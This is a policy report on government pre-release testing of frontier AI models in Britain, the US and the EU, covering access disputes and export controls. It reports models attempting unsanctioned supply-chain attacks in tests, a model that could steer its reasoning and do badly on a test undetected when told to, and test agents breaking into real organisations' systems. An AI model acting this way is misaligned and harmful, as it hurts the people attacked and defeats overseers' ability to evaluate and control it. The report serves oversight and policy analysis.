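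OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under its risk rules. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this means Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an account by the security company Socket, describes attempted attacks on simulated open-source maintainers. No real maintainer or project was involved. A supply-chain attack means tampering with software that other people rely on in order to reach their systems. UK AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity of this kind more often than previous OpenAI models.

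This result seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol 73, according to Socket. Both findings may be right, because OpenAI used everyday programming work, in which serious flags were very rare for either model, while UK AISI looked for one particular kind of attack. Astra is also the better hacker and may manage attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol could not, which may explain part of the difference.

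A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation. Testers can look for signs of this in its reasoning, but OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's and that Astra had more control over it. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave the models rules about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was moderately long, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. Astra could also do badly on a test without being caught when OpenAI told it to. These results suggest that access to a model's reasoning may become less useful to testers. They are not evidence that Astra misled the British testers, because OpenAI had asked for concealment in most of these cases.

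OpenAI reported the British test in the system card it published with the model, so the company had the findings before release. UK AISI published its own account on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch.

### What the companies and Britain gain

The companies get their models tested by specialists in biology, hacking and jailbreaks, and British taxpayers pay for it. OpenAI also values governments' national security expertise, and argues that outside scrutiny builds trust in its products and encourages people to adopt them. But its engineers had to prepare special versions of the system and work through the results. The July incident added the risk that a tester would lose control of a model and the developer would share the blame.

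The tests give Britain early warning of what new American models can do. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on protecting their systems, and uses its estimates of progress to help the government prepare. Its tests of Mythos Preview gave officials direct evidence that a model could take over a weakly defended network, so they did not have to rely on Anthropic's description. The warning is useful only if it comes before attackers have the same ability. In 2026 UK AISI estimated that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. On that estimate, Britain has roughly half a year after seeing an ability in a new American model before anyone can download a model that has it.

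The institute also announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. A partnership with Microsoft followed in May 2026, covering tests of high-risk capabilities and of safeguards, as well as research on how society can withstand harm from AI. An agreement with a company does not guarantee access, however, because the US government can still withhold a model from Britain, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

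### Whether the tests made releases safer

The work on OpenAI's safeguards is the best evidence that British access makes releases safer. While OpenAI was preparing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for release, UK AISI found specific weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its products in response. It is harder to say how much safer this made the public. OpenAI ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, and those testers might have found some of the same faults. The company also noted that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without the institute's privileged access, so ordinary attackers may never have found them.

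Testing a model after its release can also lead to fixes. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in the released version of ChatGPT Agent that could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but early access matters more for faults that take longer to correct.

There is much less evidence that the hacking tests changed anything. In its accounts of the tests on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, UK AISI mentions no changes that Anthropic or OpenAI made because of the results. OpenAI did add strong protections to Astra, including monitoring for misbehaviour whenever customers use the model with tools. But it says its experience using Astra internally shaped these safeguards, and does not credit the British test.

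No American developer is known to have delayed a release because of a British test. The closest case is OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026. Citing its internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. On 18 August it said it had temporarily paused part of the training of some models intended for release. Outlook Business linked the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to concerns about Astra. The British incident had become public two weeks earlier and may have added to the pressure, but there is no direct evidence that it affected the decision.

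A developer could also have postponed a launch without telling anyone. Companies seldom announce release dates far in advance, and UK AISI often keeps its findings confidential, so outsiders would probably not notice a delay of a week or two.

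## How Washington withheld new models from Britain in 2026

UK AISI was able to run its tests in 2025 and 2026 because the developers agreed to them and the US government did not object. During 2026 the US government began deciding which foreigners could use the newest American models, and when.

### American testing expands

In May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, adding to its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the center had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers were giving it versions with reduced safeguards. The new agreements also allow tests in classified environments. American testers can presumably use classified information in their questions there, whereas British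 testers had promised the companies not to put any into the models.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for early access to AI models. Under the framework, a developer can give the American government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The decision depends on how good a model is at hacking, and the threshold is classified. Developers may help the government choose the trusted partners, according to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The White House stressed in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial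 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that the order did not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models.

### The June suspension

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, which goes to a limited group of customers, is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. UK AISI and the US government had both helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. According to the Miami Herald, a person close to Anthropic said the US government had also approved the release.

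On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality.

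The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new export rule normally requires. American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, as Lawfare explained. The letter could therefore apply to foreign staff in San Francisco.

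The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and lawyers questioned whether it applied. According to the Harvard Law Review, the department cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a rule about military-intelligence users from countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. That rule is a poor basis for excluding every foreigner, and the department did not explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export law, because it controlled who could use a model, while earlier controls covered transfers of technology. The department withdrew the requirement before anyone had settled these questions.

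The reasons for the suspension are only partly known. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details, but that the company understood the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of this. It said the technique consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. TechNews' *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因* (2026) gives a further reason, citing a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that a group linked to China had gained access to an Anthropic model. This would fit the department's choice of the military-intelligence rule better than the jailbreak does.

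None of these reasons concerned Britain, but the letter's wording covered all foreign nationals, including British testers. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had tested both models before release and that they were now unavailable worldwide, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She did not say whether the institute had lost access. If it had, it had access again by 25 July, when it was running Mythos 5 in the hacking tests that went wrong. The suspension probably prevented little British testing, since the pre-release work was complete.

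Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "trusted" US organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to an unnamed source in *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), a New York Post story. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

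### Mythos 5.1 and the request to test in America first

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, again with relaxed safeguards and only for approved partners, but this time UK AISI was not given access to test it. The Financial Times reported the exclusion and wrote that British officials saw it as a sign of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. IT Pro called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, but Anthropic had also released Claude 3 without a British test in 2024. By 2026, however, the institute had come to expect access.

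Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged the exclusion that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee. According to The Indian Express, the institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. De Zoete added that the institute still saw some of the world's most capable models before release, and gave GPT-6 Astra as an example. Mint quoted him as saying that the institute's relationships allowed it to test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". The institute could test such a range and still miss an important model.

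It is less clear who decided to exclude Britain. The Greek news site Enikos reported in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* that Anthropic wrote it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. The government therefore had some say in who could use the model, though it may not have ordered the exclusion. The June settlement may also have contributed. IT Pro reported that Anthropic had offered Washington expanded early access in order to end the dispute over export controls.

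On 24 September Politico reported a wider restriction. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) took these to be the models covered by the request.

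Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person with knowledge of the matter and a senior American official. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British official may also have been the first of Politico's sources, so the account of the request comes from two or three people. It is fairly credible because they include an official from each government. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Bloomberg.

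The American official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before the companies shared them with partners. The official explained that "they're American companies" and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model". But UK AISI had tested Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Astra before their releases. The official could still be right if American agencies had finished with each of those models before the British began, or if the policy concerned only who went first. Bloomberg, however, described the request as a change of policy.

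How far the companies complied is also uncertain. Politico thought Anthropic appeared to have complied, based on its handling of Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic was then withholding that model from every foreign organisation, and may have been doing so before the White House's request. There was no comparable evidence about OpenAI.

### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

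Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed this the next day in a speech, saying that Britain had been working with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. He said UK AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

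Narayan's statement is good evidence that early access had resumed, but weaker evidence of which access Britain had recovered. The request Politico described went to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the only model Narayan named was Google's. He did not list the others, so it remains unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond that model, and Narayan's word "retain" fits their position.

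Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, it lasted 40 days. The White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it, but may have done so before, between or after those two September dates.

Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models.

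### Security or protectionism

One security reason to test in America first is that officials who get early access to a model that can break into networks can repair some of the weaknesses it finds in government systems before many people can use it. Each additional tester also increases the risk that the model will be stolen. UK AISI had given Washington a reason for caution in July, when it failed to notice for three days that its agents were acting against real people on the internet, though none of the officials quoted in September mentioned the incident.

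But securing American systems does not obviously require keeping a model from an allied government's testers. The two countries had tested models in the same weeks in 2024, and British testers might find a fault that the Americans had missed. If the New York Post's source was right, Washington was not very strict about secrecy at home either, since more than 100 companies and institutions received Mythos 5 in June while the controls on foreigners were still in force. If theft was the main worry, giving the model to 100 new users would have been riskier than giving it to one institute that already knew it.

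"Protectionist" is not quite the right word either, because protectionism usually means sheltering domestic companies from foreign competitors, and UK AISI sells no models. The word fits better if it means that a government reserves a strategic technology for its own side. The official's remark that the developers are "American companies" suggests this second meaning, since it concerns who owns the models rather than what they can do.

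*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as "securitisation", in which a government treats access to a technology as a matter of national security and a small group of officials then decides it outside ordinary public debate. RUSI published it in June, before the request that Politico reported. Its main complaint about the executive order was that the American government would see a model first under a classified threshold, so no outsider could check the criteria. It accepted that governments may have good reasons to ask for access, and pointed to the European Union's AI Act, a published law that sets out the regulator's powers. A request that is not an order can still influence developers strongly because, as RUSI noted, being a trusted partner of Washington can help them win government contracts.

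The September request fits the security explanation fairly well. According to Politico, the request applied only until American agencies had finished their tests, and the administration dropped it within weeks. Mythos 5.1 is harder to explain this way, because American organisations were already using the model when an allied government could not test it.

Even a rule adopted purely for security could end British pre-release testing by leaving too little time for it. If American agencies use the full 30 days that the June order allows and the developer launches the model the day after, Britain gets no pre-release test, even though nobody has forbidden one. UK AISI's most thorough tests take several weeks, so a developer would have to hold back a finished model for perhaps two months to let both governments test it in turn. Few would do that in a competitive market. The problem disappears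 if the two institutes test at the same time, or if the American review ends well before the launch.

### A legal duty to submit models

After the summer's events, more British politicians wanted a law requiring developers to submit their models. The government had resisted this for some time. In July 2025, when asked about statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, a minister said that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use by existing regulators (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

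The Lords returned to the subject four days after the June suspension. One peer said UK AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister neither confirmed nor denied this. Anthropic had said no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Testers could still have found narrower ones, so both accounts may be true. The peer wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister replied that regulators in each sector were best placed to deal with the risks.

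By July the government had softened its position slightly. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan told MPs legislation could eventually form part of its approach, but stressed that UK AISI already had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. That assurance became harder to rely on in September.

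On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the most detailed case for a law so far. The committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's protections. It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from UK AISI. The regulator would be able to demand independent checks of a developer's safety claims, delay or prohibit a model's deployment, and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

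Such powers would address a weakness unrelated to Washington. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the institute can currently advise a developer to reduce a risk but cannot make it do so. If a separate body held the powers, UK AISI could remain an adviser and might keep more of developers' trust. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. However, they would still expect UK AISI's findings to reach the British regulator.

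If British law had required Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5 in June 2026, the company could not have obeyed both that law and the binding American order it was under. As an American company, it would almost certainly have obeyed the American order. A British duty that applied when a developer released a model in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it there.

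A legal duty to submit models would have been most useful against the September request, because the White House had, as far as is known, asked the companies rather than ordered them. OpenAI and Anthropic could have answered that British law required them to submit any model they meant to sell in Britain. They might still have preferred to please Washington by launching later in Britain, so the duty's effect would depend on how much the British market was worth to them.

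Parliament would also have to decide what developers must submit. The July incident involved models with software tools and open internet access, and testing the model alone might not have revealed the same behaviour. But a law that covered every combination of model and tools would be very hard to apply.

### Work that needs no early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that UK AISI should depend less on seeing models first. Institutes and private testers in several countries, including the United States, already use the institute's free testing software, Inspect, which it could develop into a common standard. The institute could also help the government set requirements for companies that test AI used in critical infrastructure, and a national accreditation body could then certify the companies that meet them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggest research on ways to identify AI agents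 and trace what they do. They concede that part of this would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit, and warn against overstretching its technical staff.

Narayan said in October that two government pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and that officials were working to fix them faster. Getting the newest model a few weeks late would do little harm to this defensive work.

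Britain would also keep most of its early warning if the institute could test closed models only from launch day, because open-weight models take some months to catch up with closed ones at hacking. The institute could use most of that time to warn British organisations. RUSI similarly cautions against treating pre-release access as better in itself, because tests before deployment are a limited guide to what a model adds in a real operation. But Britain would lose the chance to have faults fixed before launch, which was the most useful part of its work on OpenAI's biological safeguards. And if a developer never offers a model in Britain, as with Mythos 5.1 in September, the institute would have no British launch after which to test it.

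A more expensive idea is for Britain to build its own model. Lord Tarassenko, a senior adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that the institute could lead a team to train one for millions of pounds. The minister was noncommittal. She argued that sovereignty also meant controlling parts of the supply chain that other countries need, and pointed to a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. A British model would give users an alternative if Washington cut them off again, but it would not help anyone find out what the newest American model can do. If Britain made hardware that American developers needed, it might be able to bargain for that information, though this would take years.

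### Relying on the relationship

For now Britain mostly relies on persuasion, which worked in October. In return, it can offer the American government useful findings from UK AISI, the best-funded body of its kind.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, has tried to turn this expertise into diplomatic influence. At the end of November he called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He asked the companies to be transparent, and offered UK AISI's help to them and to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. All of this depends on their consent. In September Trump had dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

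The relationship would be more dependable if the two governments put their agreement in writing. The June order provides for "trusted partners" who receive models after the American government. Britain could ask that UK AISI be one of them, with a fixed number of weeks to test each model before launch, or that it be allowed to test alongside CAISI. A written agreement would make it harder for an official to exclude Britain with an informal request, though a president could still impose export controls. A British legal duty could also give developers their own reason to leave time for both governments' tests.

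## What the European Union and other partners can test

The European Union already has much of the law that British MPs called for in November 2026. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to demand access to a foreign company's model and fine the company if it refuses. Yet the EU's cybersecurity agency did not get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 until September, three months after Anthropic's approved customers. UK AISI had tested the same model before its release without any legal powers.

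### What the Commission may demand

The AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a developer places on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

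The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces these duties. It starts with written questions to the developer. If the answers aren't enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the law, the office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the independent scientists who advise it. *Article 92*, a European Commission page that reproduces this part of the Act, sets out both grounds. The second is broad enough to cover most frontier models, but the office must first consult a board of the member states, and it must state its purpose and reasons in any request for access.

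Article 92 itself mentions only access through source code and through APIs, which customers' software uses to send queries to a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), dated 20 July, goes much further. It lets the Commission ask for the weights, for access to the computers that host the model, and for permission to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, which would presumably include a helpful-only version if staff use one. It can set a deadline and a minimum speed, so a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow for testing.

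On paper, the European Commission has more power to test models than Britain has ever had. The companies refused to discuss giving British officials the model weights, and they stopped logging British tests only as part of a compromise. The Commission can order a developer to switch off logs that would record what the Commission's testers do.

It is less clear who would do the testing. In June 2026 CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argued that the AI Office needed to be able to evaluate hacking abilities in-house so that it would not depend on developers' claims about their own models. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to a choice. The contract rule protects the experts' independence, but it may make it harder to appoint the private testers with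 the most experience of frontier models, since many of them gained it by working for the companies.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission does not have to show that the model is dangerous, because refusing access is itself an offence. Before fining a company, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

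### Models that are not yet on the European market

Under Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. A developer that is still testing a finished model in California, with no European users, is therefore mostly outside the Act. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), published when the Commission's powers took effect, said the Commission could evaluate models before release, but the text of the Act gives this little support.

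In the Commission's view, however, a developer can place a model on the market without a public launch if it uses the model internally for work that is essential to a service it provides to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly thinks a case can be made that the Act applies to AI systems once a company deploys them internally, and that the exemption covers only earlier work, such as training. If a developer relied on an unreleased model to run a product it sold in Europe, the Commission might have grounds to test the model before any customer could use it directly. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

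The Commission may at least learn of a model well before launch, because the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will.

The rules of July 2026 also let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. This power would be hard to use to stop a launch. The Commission needs prima facie evidence that the developer has broken the Act, which is hard to find while the Act does not yet cover what the developer is doing. A failure to notify the Commission might count as a breach.

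The accidents of summer 2026 led to a dispute over whether the EU could act against a developer for something that happened in testing. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had also broken into the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

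A Commission official cited in the Italian site Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the Act's rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped from the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. Some legal experts disagree, because the models were still in testing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that Article 2(8) does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, which might help the Commission. But that phrase most naturally describes a planned trial, and nobody had planned for the agents to attack real companies. Under the official's reading, the Commission could step in only after a model had escaped, so European testers still wouldn't get an unreleased model to examine.

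So far the Commission has mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to the 29th. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking. Bloomberg's unnamed sources, relayed by the Greek site Newsit, expected formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Such requests come before an evaluation, and at this pace a new model would be on sale long before the AI Office had finished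 gathering information about it.

At the start of December, Hungary proposed a more direct solution, which was to require independent evaluators inside the companies that develop frontier models, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, which relays a Politico report. These evaluators could see a model long before launch. But the EU has very few such companies, so the proposal would achieve little without American agreement. Hungary's technology minister called for the EU to push for an international deal.

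### The dispute over Mythos

The EU's attempts to get access to Claude Mythos began before any of these powers existed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had far-reaching hacking abilities and gave a preview version to a small group of mainly American companies, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software before others exploited them. On 17 April the Commission said it was in talks with Anthropic about models not yet available in the EU, as RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* reported. Its spokesman pointed out that Anthropic had committed to the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission could cite the code as a reason to ask about the risks, but could not use it to get the model.

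By May the Commission had been trying for weeks to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model without success, its spokesman said, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI, by contrast, was offering the AI Office its own model for security work, along with briefings. That month 30 members of the European Parliament asked for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to be able to test the new systems. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, wrote that Anthropic turned down an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because it came at short notice. The Commission's spokesman responded by warning that once the AI Office's powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access".

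Anthropic may not have been free to give the Commission access. It regarded Washington's clearance as a precondition for giving any foreign government access, according to a CNBC report relayed by Quartz (2026). Bloomberg had reported that Washington cited national security in blocking at least some of Anthropic's earlier attempts to share Mythos more widely. A refusal from Anthropic could therefore have been the company's choice, the American government's, or both, and the Commission could put legal pressure only on the company.

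At the end of May, Commission officials planned to travel to San Francisco to ask in person for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The trip seemed to work, because on 1 June Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported, again citing unnamed sources, that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that try out Mythos before a wider release. The Commission was more guarded, and its spokesman told Reuters (2026) that it welcomed "the latest developments on potential future access".

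Eleven days later the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 without a licence. On 1 July, the day after the department withdrew these export controls, the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation had not yet led to access and said it would "intensify" the talks, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Later that month members of the European Parliament questioned an Anthropic employee at a public hearing. Access came on or shortly before 10 September, ten weeks after the controls ended, so they cannot explain the whole delay.

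On that day the Commission's spokesman said ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and already had OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Astra had come out a week earlier. Anthropic had replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but ENISA did not have the newer version.

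### Whether the law helped

Anthropic seems to have given ENISA access to Mythos 5 voluntarily. The spokesman credited "constructive engagement" and did not mention a legal demand. The model also went to ENISA, whereas Article 92 assigns evaluations to the AI Office or experts it appoints. And OpenAI gave ENISA access in July, before the Commission's powers took effect. The Italian site TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA* instead described ENISA's access as one of the first practical uses of the AI Act, which fits the timing, since Anthropic gave access less than six weeks after those powers began.

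The law could still have influenced the talks. Mythos 5 was available only to approved partners, so Anthropic might have argued that it was not on the European market. But Fable 5, which Anthropic had been selling worldwide again since the end of June, is the same underlying model with more safeguards. The Commission could have replied that the model was already on the market and that it was entitled to examine a version without the added safeguards. Nobody is known to have tested this argument, but it gave Anthropic's lawyers a reason to prefer an agreement.

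If a developer offers no version of a model in Europe, the Commission has a much weaker case. The Act therefore gives the Commission the least power over the models that developers consider too dangerous to sell widely. Like the law that British MPs want, the Act also could not secure access to a model that the US government had barred from export.

ENISA's access also differs from UK AISI's. The best-documented result so far is that ENISA used an OpenAI model to check the code of an EU project and found four flaws, one of them serious (Clubic, *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*). The serious flaw was in Vulnerability-Lookup, a program for tracking security flaws. The program did not check whether an account-recovery link had already been used, so an attacker could reuse the link to reset a password and take over the account.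 The developers have since fixed it. This is useful defensive work that shows what the model can do for OpenAI's customers, but it provides little evidence of how the model behaves without safeguards or how easily someone could jailbreak it. ENISA and the EU's research centre are building their own testing platform.

France and Germany have their own agreements with OpenAI, similar to ENISA's. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software.

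### The international network

Governments can also test models together. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of a network of government institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

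The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint exercise before that meeting. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a given text. They wanted to know whether they could reproduce each other's results, and looked at how small differences in method changed the scores. Meta had published the model's weights four months earlier, so the institutes didn't need anyone's permission to test it.

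A second exercise, led by Singapore, tested two more released models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The institutes gave them harmful requests in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. On average, the safeguards were somewhat weaker in the other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. The institutes also found that people had to check the automated grader's results. An English-speaking tester could easily miss weaknesses in other languages, which is a good reason for more governments to take part.

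In the third exercise, published in July 2025, the institutes tested agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. They used tasks from public test sets and focused on how to run such tests well, rather than on what the models could do. Members of the network can do this kind of work without sharing anything secret. It makes their results easier to compare, but it does not give a smaller member access to an American company's unreleased models.

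### Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India

The first five of these countries joined the Bletchley agreement on testing in 2023, and India did not. The agreement gave no signatory a right of access to any particular model. Like Britain, all six can test an American model only if its developer is willing and Washington does not object. The American restrictions of 2026 made no exception for them. The June export controls applied to their citizens, and when Anthropic at first kept Mythos 5.1 within the United States, it shut out all six governments along with Britain. Even a close ally with its own testing institute and good relations with Anthropic could not have examined the model during that period.

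## American government tests of DeepSeek and other Chinese models

The US government can test many leading Chinese models without asking anyone, because their developers publish the weights. CAISI downloads a model after its release and runs it on servers it controls. Between September 2025 and September 2026, it published assessments of models from three Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI).

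Chinese developers publish little about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine had results by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The developers may have run other tests privately.

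### What CAISI can and cannot learn from the weights

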